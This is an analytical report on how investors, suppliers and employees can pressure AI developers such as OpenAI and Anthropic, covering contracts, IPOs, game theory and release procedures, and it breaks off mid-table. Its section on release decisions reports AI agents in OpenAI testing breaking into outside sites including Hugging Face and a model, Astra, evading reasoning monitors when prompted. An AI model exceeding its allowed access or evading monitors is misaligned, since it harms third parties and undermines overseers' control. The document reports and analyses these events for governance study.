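A developer that denies its investors votes still needs their money. They can refuse to fund the next round or write conditions into their contracts. Suppliers control chips and data centres that a developer cannot quickly replace, and employees who own shares can apply pressure from inside. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff and Microsoft brought Sam Altman back although neither had a vote on the board. If the same pressures can determine when a developer starts selling a dangerous model, special voting rules protect the public much less than their designers hoped.

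*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, examined what large backers get in place of votes. It covered Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. All three investors also rent out computing power. Besides equity, they had some rights to a share of the developers' revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to consultation, control over certain decisions and exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of each investment on that investor's cloud services. The investors could also see technical and business information that outsiders could not.

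The staff were mainly concerned about competition, for example that a developer might find it too expensive to change suppliers. That is also a governance problem, because a board that can't change suppliers has to stay on good terms with its current one.

### The next round of funding

Investors without votes have already helped change how OpenAI is governed. When it raised money in October 2024, the new investors reportedly obtained a right to turn their stakes into debt if the company did not restructure within two years. In spring 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, and disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion unless OpenAI restructured by the end of the year. These investors could not elect a director, but they made it very expensive for the board to keep the old structure. OpenAI removed the caps on their profits in October 2025, but the nonprofit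 kept its right to appoint the board after the two attorneys general intervened.

Such conditions work best when a company will soon need more money, as OpenAI probably will. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in computing contracts that OpenAI has signed, about six times what it raised in March 2026, though the count includes some maximum amounts that OpenAI may never spend. In December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reported that OpenAI had lowered the valuation it wanted from private investors to $1.25 trillion. A lower valuation gives investors more room to negotiate other terms.

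No public evidence shows that an investor has made funding conditional on the release of a particular model. But investors may not need to ask, because directors who have to raise money in a few months know that holding back a model now could lower the company's valuation.

### Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI

Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by October 2025, when the restructuring gave it a 27% stake worth about $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025). If Microsoft bought none of the new shares in March 2026, its stake has since been diluted to about 23%. The stake gives Microsoft little power over the board. Its contract with OpenAI has mattered more, and the two companies have rewritten it twice since the summer of 2025.

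| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | Excluded AGI | To 2032, including AGI | To 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Who could establish that AGI had arrived | OpenAI alone | An independent expert panel had to verify it | AGI no longer affects OpenAI's payments |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | The same, until the panel verified AGI | The same percentage to 2030, up to a fixed total |
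| Cloud services | Microsoft had a right of first refusal | OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion more; Microsoft lost first refusal | OpenAI may sell through any cloud, but products normally reach Microsoft's first |

The October terms come from OpenAI and press reports, and the April terms from Microsoft (2026).

The clause on AGI began as a safeguard against OpenAI's largest investor, but it gave OpenAI a commercial motive to declare AGI early. Fortune reported that Microsoft worried about this. An independent panel was a sensible remedy because it separated a judgement about the technology from the two companies' interests.

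The panel's role did not last long. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding on it were unchanged. Two months later they agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison (2026) compared the two statements and concluded that the clause was no longer in effect.

The longer licence affects control more than the payments do. OpenAI's directors can no longer keep AGI from Microsoft before 2032 by declaring that it exists. The October announcement mentioned safety guardrails for such models but did not describe them. Microsoft may also build AGI without OpenAI, which the earlier agreement forbade, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explained. Under the October terms, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared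 AGI, its models had to stay within a limit on computing power, which OpenAI said was far larger than the systems that trained the leading models of the time. Microsoft therefore gained by contract some of what a board seat might have given it.

Microsoft also gave up a lot, at a time when OpenAI had other offers. Amazon had announced plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI alongside a cloud deal. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the cloud deal but took no legal action, according to the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2026).

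OpenAI now divides most of its computing contracts among three suppliers. According to AIStockWire, Oracle's contracts are worth about $300 billion, Microsoft's $250 billion and Amazon's roughly $138 billion. Microsoft could have stopped the company in 2023 by refusing to supply computing. A refusal today would still cause serious trouble, but OpenAI could turn to other suppliers.

Microsoft would also damage its own business by cutting OpenAI off. It booked $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI owed it another $6.0 billion at the end of that year, according to Microsoft's annual report (Prior, 2026).

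### Amazon and Google as owners of Anthropic

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, each more than the seven founders combined. Neither can vote on directors, because both hold nonvoting Class N shares. These shares carry the same claim on profits as the public's Class A shares, but they have a vote only where the law requires one, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

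Both companies have also agreed to limit their ownership, Amazon to 12% and Google to 14.99%. (Amazon's 14.6% stake is above its limit, presumably because the contract counts shares differently.) The investors' lack of votes protects Anthropic more than these limits do, because each investor can waive its own limit, as Zinner (2026) points out in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

Amazon's limit matters because much of its investment consists of loans that convert into shares. According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, the loans have a principal of $6.2 billion and convert into 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 each. At the listing price of $83, those shares were worth about $152.8 billion. Amazon received only 293 million of them at the listing and can receive the rest only as the limit allows. Without the limit,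 it would own 23.6% of the company.

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Its interest, including shares it has yet to receive, was worth about $289 billion at the listing price. Amazon therefore has a strong reason to want Anthropic to grow, and an equally strong reason to supply it with enough computing power.

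More of Anthropic's suppliers became shareholders when it listed. Anthropic's closing announcement (2026) reported that the public offering raised $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the rest. Seven technology companies paid another $26.0 billion for new Class N shares at the offering price. Google and the chip designer NVIDIA paid $10 billion each, and AMD, also a chip designer, paid $2.5 billion. Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft paid $1 billion each, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC paid $500 million.

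Technology companies supplied about 22% of the $119.5 billion total and got no votes for it. Zinner adds that Google and AMD had already promised $12.5 billion of this money, subject to conditions, and now paid it at once.

### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Anthropic's commitments kept growing while it prepared to go public. Early in November it put them at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion.

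The table sets out five of the largest arrangements, from accounts of the filings by Zinner, Rijo and Cape Fear Advisors.

| Supplier | What Anthropic agreed to pay | Can Anthropic leave? | The supplier's money in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy | 14.6% stake; up to $15 billion more |
| Google | About $121.3 billion to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to remedy | 13.4% stake; up to $10 billion more |
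| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion to June 2033 | As above, and it can drop capacity that never arrives | Shares, including $1 billion bought at the listing |
| Broadcom | About $125.2 billion over five years | A default can make much of the rent due at once | $1 billion of shares; up to $42 billion of credit for rent |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | None reported |

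Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft minimum payments even if it uses less computing power than it expected, which makes delaying a model more expensive. Computing and infrastructure took 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Suppose a delay loses the company a fifth of one quarter's revenue, or $3.4 billion. If it paid only for the computing it used, and its bill fell in line with revenue, it would save about $1.9 billion and be $1.5 billion worse off. If the whole bill is fixed, it loses the full $3.4 billion. Fixed payments can therefore more than double the loss from a delay, without any request from a supplier.

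Buying computing at short notice would avoid these commitments, but it costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third, which it attributed mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term computing and a $2.0 billion charge for its donation-matching programme.

Anthropic still doesn't have enough computing capacity. Nick Patience, a technology analyst, cites a November survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT. Patience thinks using several suppliers protects Anthropic, but the big cloud companies still have considerable influence over its costs because they own most of the capacity. Smaller suppliers are less dependable. One of them, Lambda, missed a deadline on a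 $34.9 billion contract, which Anthropic may now end.

The cloud companies also sell Claude to their own customers. Their online marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic in AI. If one of them steered its customers towards another model, it could hurt Anthropic without breaking any promise to supply computing power.

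### Could a backer force a launch?

Suppose Anthropic's board decides to delay its next model by six months because of a worrying test result, but the company's backers want the model released. What could the backers do?

Amazon and Google cannot vote against Anthropic's directors. They also cannot cut off Anthropic's computing without risk, because a serious breach that they failed to remedy would let Anthropic stop making its minimum payments. Amazon will pay its remaining $15 billion in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, so a delayed launch need not affect the payments.

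Google's remaining $10 billion is less certain, because it depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can defer funding if that revenue falls below a target, so a safety decision that reduced revenue could delay the money. Of the public terms, this one most directly ties safety decisions to an investor's funding. Rijo noted that Anthropic blacked out the figures in the published contract, so outsiders cannot tell how close it is to the target. Anthropic says it has always exceeded its targets.

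The sum at risk, Google's $10 billion, is small for a company this rich. It is about 4% of the company's earlier cash and listing proceeds, which together come to about $248 billion, less whatever the company spent in between.

Broadcom's terms are harsher. It supplies chips, leases them to Anthropic and has agreed to lend up to $42 billion for the rent. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that this combination creates "potential conflicts of interest", as KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reported. The loans carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic takes them out during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. A $1 billion loan left unpaid for five years would grow to $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher. If Anthropic missed certain payments, it could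 owe a large part of the lease at once while losing access to some of the credit. But these penalties follow from unpaid bills, so Anthropic can delay a model without triggering them if it keeps paying its rent.

SpaceX has the simplest threat. From early 2027, it can cancel its computing deal with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. Cancelling would cost SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month in rent and might leave Anthropic short of computing power for months. But SpaceX owns a rival developer, so it has little reason to hurry Anthropic's next model to market. Google has little reason to either, because a delay at Anthropic would help its Gemini models, even though its 13.4% stake in Anthropic would lose value. A competitor with this kind of power is more likely to weaken a cautious developer than to force it to launch.

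Anthropic's cash would cover the bills due over the next year about three and a half times, so its backers probably could not force it to abandon a six-month delay. For a pause of several years, the company would need either steady revenue from older models or new investors, because its cash is only a little over a quarter of its total commitments. OpenAI's position is harder to judge because it has published no comparable filing, and most of its computing contracts have no publicly known cancellation terms.

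Zinner cautions that a supplier's contractual rights are not evidence that it has used them to pressure Anthropic. No public case supports the fear that a supplier would use such rights to change a safety decision at either company.

### Employees who own shares

Money and alternative computing suppliers do little to protect a developer from pressure by its own staff. A developer with $248 billion can rent computers elsewhere, but it could not replace most of its researchers in a week. OpenAI's employees have already made its board reverse a decision, which no investor or supplier is known to have done alone.

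Anthropic's employees have a great deal at stake. Cape Fear Advisors counts about 18.1 billion shares once the company has issued all it has promised, compared with 13.2 billion outstanding just after the listing. Amazon's notes account for 1.5 billion of the difference. Most of the rest, worth very roughly $270 billion at the listing price, consists of stock options, unvested stock (which employees receive only if they stay long enough) and smaller items such as donation matching. If a safety delay cut the share price by a tenth, the holders would together lose about $27 billion on paper.

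The listing could weaken or strengthen this pressure. Anthropic's staff do not depend on a single large share sale, as OpenAI's did in 2023. They can sell on the stock market once any restrictions expire, and those who have already sold have less to lose from a delay. But everyone can now see daily how board decisions affect the share price. Employees who quit also forfeit unvested stock, which discourages them from leaving over either a reckless launch or a cautious delay unless a rival makes up the loss.

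A mass threat by employees to leave is therefore the pressure most likely to overturn a safety decision at a developer with plenty of cash. At a developer running short of cash, new investors could overturn one more quietly by insisting on a launch before they pay. Both kinds of pressure have changed how OpenAI is run, the first through Altman's return and the second through the end of the profit caps, but neither is known to have forced the release of a model that a board wanted to hold back.

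## How developers compete over governance

Investors, customers and staff who can pressure one developer can also choose another. A researcher can join the company that seems most careful, and a bank can buy its AI from the supplier least likely to collapse. Developers therefore advertise their governance as well as their models.

### What a good reputation brings in

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI more than two years before its board dismissed Sam Altman. Time reported that their experience there made them want to do things differently. Venture capitalists usually tell founders to innovate on the product, not the company's structure, but Anthropic's founders ignored them. OpenAI's crisis convinced Dario Amodei that Anthropic's structure "was the right approach".

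Anthropic's reputation for caution helped it attract staff. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's safety work, quit in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. He objected to OpenAI's priorities and culture rather than to who elected its board, so his move is better evidence that seeming careful helps a developer recruit than that having a trust does.

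Money now makes such moves harder to interpret. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. A job there would be attractive regardless of what the applicant thought of the Trust.

Customers, by contrast, seem to want stability from governance. During OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's investors and clients kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, partly because directors elected by the Trust also owe duties to Anthropic's stockholders and so probably couldn't do anything as drastic as OpenAI's board had done. In effect, Israel was reassuring clients that Anthropic's directors had less freedom than OpenAI's to put the mission before the business. The clients had good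 reason to want a supplier that would stay in business, but that stability does not by itself make a company cautious.

Investors have praised Anthropic's leaders in similar terms. When the company raised $13 billion in September 2025, Divesh Makan of ICONIQ, which led the round, described them as "truly focused on the long term". The quotation comes from Anthropic's (2025) press release, where a lead investor would be expected to praise the company.

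Altman tried to win politicians' goodwill in 2023 by telling the US Senate about OpenAI's nonprofit control and its limits on profit. The nonprofit's charitable status later gave two attorneys general the authority to demand concessions from the company. Officials may hold a developer to the public purpose it advertises to them.

### Anthropic's pitch to public investors

Anthropic told investors on the cover of its prospectus that it had "a novel capital and corporate governance structure", and linked its public benefit status to its commitment to safety. Ortutay reported that the company also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

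The rest of the sales material was more conventional. On the website for the offering, Anthropic introduced itself as a public benefit corporation, then presented an 11-chapter video. One chapter covered frontier and safety research, three featured corporate customers, and none was named after the Trust or the board. The financial highlights included revenue more than 12 times that of a year earlier and over 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 in the previous twelve months.

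Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He thought the prospectus played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The prospectus does warn that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society", but many readers will see that as just another item in a long list of risks.

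Anthropic had already sounded less cautious than its main rival, OpenAI, that September, when both released new models. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned users its safeguards might wrongly flag legitimate work and slow or stop it. Anthropic advertised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer per session for some users doing cybersecurity work. These percentages don't separate false alarms from justified interventions, so Anthropic may have relaxed its safeguards before a share sale, or it may have become better at distinguishing legitimate requests from harmful ones.

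### The contest over listing

In late May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. That put its valuation above OpenAI's for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, which gave it the option to go public later.

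OpenAI submitted its own draft a week later. *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company might list as soon as the autumn but had not decided when.

In a post published alongside OpenAI's IPO announcement, Altman argued that AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). OpenAI's founders said much the same about Google in 2015. But OpenAI is now one of those few companies, and it has a commercial interest in wide distribution because it sells access to AI. Selling shares to the public would spread ownership of OpenAI, but the OpenAI Foundation would keep control because it would still appoint the directors.

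In September, Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". AI agents had recently broken into outside websites, including Hugging Face's. Altman also defended OpenAI's "incredibly complicated structure", saying the company had put up with it for moments like this one, when it might have to act against the obvious interests of its business and shareholders.

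OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Ma notes that the New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a 2027 listing. A major consideration was that SpaceX's shares had jumped after its IPO and then quickly fallen. Markets were still volatile in September. Staying private also means that OpenAI does not have to publish the kind of contracts and risk disclosures that Anthropic had to publish, so outsiders know less about OpenAI at a time when its chief executive thinks safety is unusually pressing.

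Still, the delay may have been expensive, because Anthropic's listing went well while OpenAI lowered the valuation it was seeking from private investors. Altman could have been sincere about safety and also glad to have a respectable reason to avoid a bad market.

Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, wrote that it was now Amodei's turn to respond to the decision. The day Altman's interview appeared, Amodei had published an essay arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly. He promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. He did not follow Altman in delaying an IPO, and Anthropic went public ten weeks later. Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, reported that the offering was a record.

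At the Nasdaq ceremony, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe. He argued that the money strengthened its resolve to do the right thing. This argument is somewhat persuasive, since the company can now afford a delay of several months.

But Amodei's promise is somewhat at odds with the prospectus. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic makes clear in the filing that it will admit the evaluators on its own but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Anthropic also tells investors there that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. A board that believed this would find it hard to wait as long as necessary.

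### What the newer laboratories chose

Two people at the centre of OpenAI's crisis later started their own companies, and neither copied the Trust or the nonprofit.

Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman and then regretted it, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to release no product until they had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and said this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. The company was for-profit, and they announced no outside body with power over its board. Investors reportedly valued it at $32 billion by April 2025.

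A company with no product can wait without disappointing customers. But it also has no revenue, so it depends entirely on its investors' patience, and its founders can abandon the plan at any time. Sutskever turned down an approach from Meta in 2025, but Gross left to join Meta that summer.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's interim chief executive for two days in 2023, founded Thinking Machines Lab, a public benefit corporation she announced in February 2025. The Information reported that Murati has one more board vote than all the other directors combined. Investors invested about $2 billion in the company in July 2025, at a valuation of $12 billion, before it had released a product.

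Murati had watched a board dismiss a chief executive and nearly destroy the company, so she had reason to make that impossible at her own. The arrangement also prevents the other directors from overruling her on a dangerous release.

### Two predictions

Amodei has long argued for a "race to the top". On this theory, a developer that adopts a good safeguard attracts staff and customers, and its rivals copy the safeguard to keep their own. The opposite prediction is that investors and staff will prefer the developer that promises the fastest growth, so careful companies will shrink or loosen their rules to survive.

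A simple example with invented figures shows where the two theories differ. Two developers would each earn $50 billion if neither spent anything on safeguards and nothing went wrong. Serious safeguards, such as months of extra testing and directors with the power to require it, cost a developer $10 billion. Each developer that goes without them creates a risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, with an expected cost of $8 billion to each company. If only one developer adopts these safeguards, $10 billion of business moves from one to the other.

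The table gives each company's profit, depending on which way that business moves.

| What the developers do | If business moves to the faster company | If business moves to the more trusted company |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | $40 billion each | $40 billion each |
| Only one is careful | Careful: $22 billion; careless: $52 billion | Careful: $42 billion; careless: $32 billion |
| Neither is careful | $34 billion each | $34 billion each |

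When business moves to the faster company, a developer earns $12 billion more by being careless, whatever its rival does. Both are therefore careless and earn $34 billion each, although they would each have earned $40 billion if both had been careful. Altman described something like this in November, when he called the rivalry between developers a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said it was a bad thing.

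When business moves to the more trusted company, being careful earns a developer $8 billion more, again whatever its rival does. Being careful becomes the more profitable choice once the careful company gains more than $2 billion of business, which is the $10 billion cost of the safeguards minus the $8 billion of accident risk that they spare the company itself.

But customers may be unable to tell real safeguards from impressive announcements. Suppose a developer can win the same trust as a careful one by spending $1 billion on a committee with no power. Against a careful rival, it would earn $41 billion, compared with $40 billion if it were actually careful. Against a careless rival, it would earn $43 billion instead of $42 billion. A race to the top therefore requires some way for outsiders to check developers' safeguards, so Amodei's offer of permanent access for evaluators is more useful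 than another promise.

The figures also leave out harm to everyone outside the industry. Even a successful race to the top would produce only as much care as customers, staff and investors are willing to reward.

### What developers copied and what they dropped

| Feature | Early adopter | Later adopters | Dropped or weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit that appoints the board | OpenAI | None of the other developers discussed here | OpenAI kept it in 2025, but the mission now outranks profit only on safety and security |
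| Cap on investors' profits | OpenAI, 2019 | None | OpenAI dropped it in 2025 |
| Benefit corporation | Anthropic, 2021 | xAI, Thinking Machines, OpenAI | xAI dropped it in 2024 |
| Trust that elects most directors | Anthropic, 2023 | None | Still in place |
| Extra votes for founders | Google, by 2004 | Meta, SpaceX, Thinking Machines, Anthropic | Still in place |
| Published rules for dangerous capabilities | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | OpenAI and Anthropic loosened theirs |

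The last row is the best evidence for a race to the top. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar policy within three months, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in 2025.

Competitive pressure then affected the policies themselves. Developers had copied the rules when they were easy to follow, but loosened them as the rules became more likely to restrict them. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures could not keep up.

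The legal structures follow a similar pattern. Benefit corporation status, which requires little of directors, spread to several developers. Fan and Nguyen trace the unusual structures of both Anthropic and xAI to concern about AI safety, yet xAI soon gave up its benefit corporation status. No rival adopted the profit cap or the Trust, which take money or votes away from insiders. Fortune counts only three companies in any industry that have ever let the people charged with protecting a mission override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The voting arrangement that spread most widely gives founders more power, which they would want even without competitive pressure.

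Staff have moved in both directions. Anthropic's founders and Leike left OpenAI for a company they considered more careful. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, went to Meta in 2025, and two other co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. These departures are poor evidence that competition selects against restraint, because OpenAI's directors have more formal power over their chief executive than Thinking Machines' directors have over Murati. Money and computing power probably explain more of these moves than governance does. In September 2026 a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

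### Do investors pay less for unusual governance?

If investors dislike restraint, they should pay less for shares in a company whose structure allows it. Ortutay writes that shareholders generally do not prefer the public benefit form, because it gives more power to the board. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* (2026), a press article from June, warned that Anthropic's structure could lead to delays and "a knockdown in valuation". PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 but expected the public filing to move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5, which meant it could fall much further than it could rise. The unknowns it listed included founder control and the future of the Trust.

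The filing then confirmed both founder control and the Trust, and investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic had offered them at $70 to $78 and sold them at $83 (Vonk, *Anthropic goes public*, 2026). The price rose on the first day of trading (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Buyers also could not count on removing the Trust later. NPR reports that dissolving it requires the consent of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the shareholders, so any one co-founder could block the move.

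A more direct comparison comes from the private sale that accompanied the IPO. Technology companies paid $83 for shares without votes, exactly what the public paid for shares with them. Votes that can never win an election were apparently worth nothing to these buyers. (They also had other reasons to invest, since most of them supply Anthropic, and whoever buys the shares from them will generally get the votes.)

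OpenAI's history suggests the same. Its employee share sale went ahead after the 2023 crisis at an unchanged valuation, though investors may have been reassured because the board had lost.

A moderate penalty could still exist undetected. If the structure lowered Anthropic's value by 10%, a company worth $1.5 trillion would otherwise have been worth about $1.67 trillion. Nobody can value a business whose revenue has grown twelvefold in a year precisely enough to detect a difference of $167 billion.

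So the prices count against the strong version of the selection argument, in which investors refuse to fund a developer with unusual governance. They are weaker evidence that investors accept restraint, because buyers who had read the prospectus as Mowshowitz did would have expected Anthropic to behave much like any other fast-growing company and seen little reason to ask for a discount.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to find out whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. We would learn more from the share price after a pause that made Anthropic miss its target.

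## Who can stop a release, and what past conflicts show

At OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, executives normally decide whether to hold a model back for safety reasons at the risk of missing a revenue target. Nonprofit directors and trustees get involved later, if at all.

### How OpenAI decides

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges how dangerous a new model is. If testers suspect that a model could break into well-defended computer systems, for example, they report their results to this group. A "High" rating means that the model would make an existing threat significantly worse, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. A "Critical" rating means that it could create a new kind of threat, and the safeguards must also be in place during development. The group then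 recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive has chosen, makes the decision and can accept any remaining risk. Management appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without them, so the group cannot "filibuster". The board's safety committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. The framework predates the 2025 restructuring, which gave the committee its own power to stop a release. The committee probably sees important models before release, since its chair, Zico Kolter, spoke of a "final review" when he testified about the delays it had requested.

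In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply this process to its most dangerous model so far, Astra, which was still in development. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI had already been tightening security because other models had broken into Hugging Face in July. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, and the company reported "great cost and delays" to its research.

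OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. By 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it had confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published at the launch, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade the systems that monitor its written reasoning, at least when testers told it to try, so someone had to accept that risk for the release to go ahead.

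This is one of the clearest public cases of a developer slowing down for safety. But in its announcements of 18 August, 1 September and 3 September, OpenAI did not identify who ordered the pause or approved the launch, and it did not mention the safety committee. A chief executive could have done all of this without a nonprofit, either out of caution or out of worry about lawsuits, since Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement.

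OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, because the 2025 version has no detailed safeguards for such models. It promised a revision on 18 August, but Not For Private Gain found that two weeks later it rated Astra as Critical without having revised the framework, and had to improvise the protections. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet new legal requirements, while describing the older policy as its foundation. Not For Private Gain objects that the legal version leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging dangers and safeguards, so a regulator enforcing it could not require OpenAI to involve the group.

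The Hugging Face break-in also showed that a veto over releases is not enough, because the break-in happened during testing. On 27 June, OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". The AI agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed cybersecurity tests three days later. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

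OpenAI now expects its on-call teams to pause an activity that sets off its most serious alarm, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. For accidents of this kind, that rule may be more useful than the committee's veto, because part-time directors could not react in half an hour.

### How Anthropic decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive decides on releases together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the company's policy on catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans to develop or release models that follow from it.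 They tell the board and the Trust afterwards. A single release does not need its own Risk Report, though Anthropic must publish an analysis of any model significantly more capable than those it has assessed.

The trustees cannot forbid an ordinary launch, but they could block a launch under one exception. Anthropic might conclude that AI systems like its own are exposing the world to a high risk, but want to go ahead because rivals' models create much of that danger anyway. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Trust must approve the report.

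But the managers who write the report are the first to judge how large a role the argument plays, and they could avoid a vote by relying mainly on confidence in their safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis of the February version, describes a lower threshold, under which the Trust must approve any decision "partly based" on such reasoning.

Since April the trustees have also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, so managers would find it hard to give the trustees a misleading one without somebody noticing.

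Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" in Anthropic's prospectus to leave such a decision to the board. The board could still order management to wait, but it would have to act on its own initiative, and perhaps quickly, because the release policy does not normally require management to ask first. Sharma notes that a board committee helps oversee safety, and asks how Anthropic would resolve a disagreement between managers, directors and trustees. Neither the policy nor the prospectus sets out a special procedure for resolving such a disagreement.

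Outside shareholders have little power to force the trustees to act. Sharma reports that a shareholder or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes continuously for a year to enforce the trust agreement. At the listing price, that many shares would cost tens of billions of dollars. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adds that shareholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but presumably not trustees whose laxness allows an unsafe but profitable strategy.

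### Google DeepMind and Meta

In the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Google assigned the approval of safety plans to internal councils, one of which deals with AGI safety. These councils are part of the company's ordinary hierarchy, so senior executives can overrule them, and Alphabet's board can overrule the executives. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced the third version of the policy, which the company updated in April 2026.

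Meta's February 2025 framework left release decisions to senior managers, after reviews by research and product teams. Meta's directors had the formal authority to order Mark Zuckerberg to hold a model back, but he could use his majority of the shareholder votes to replace them.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
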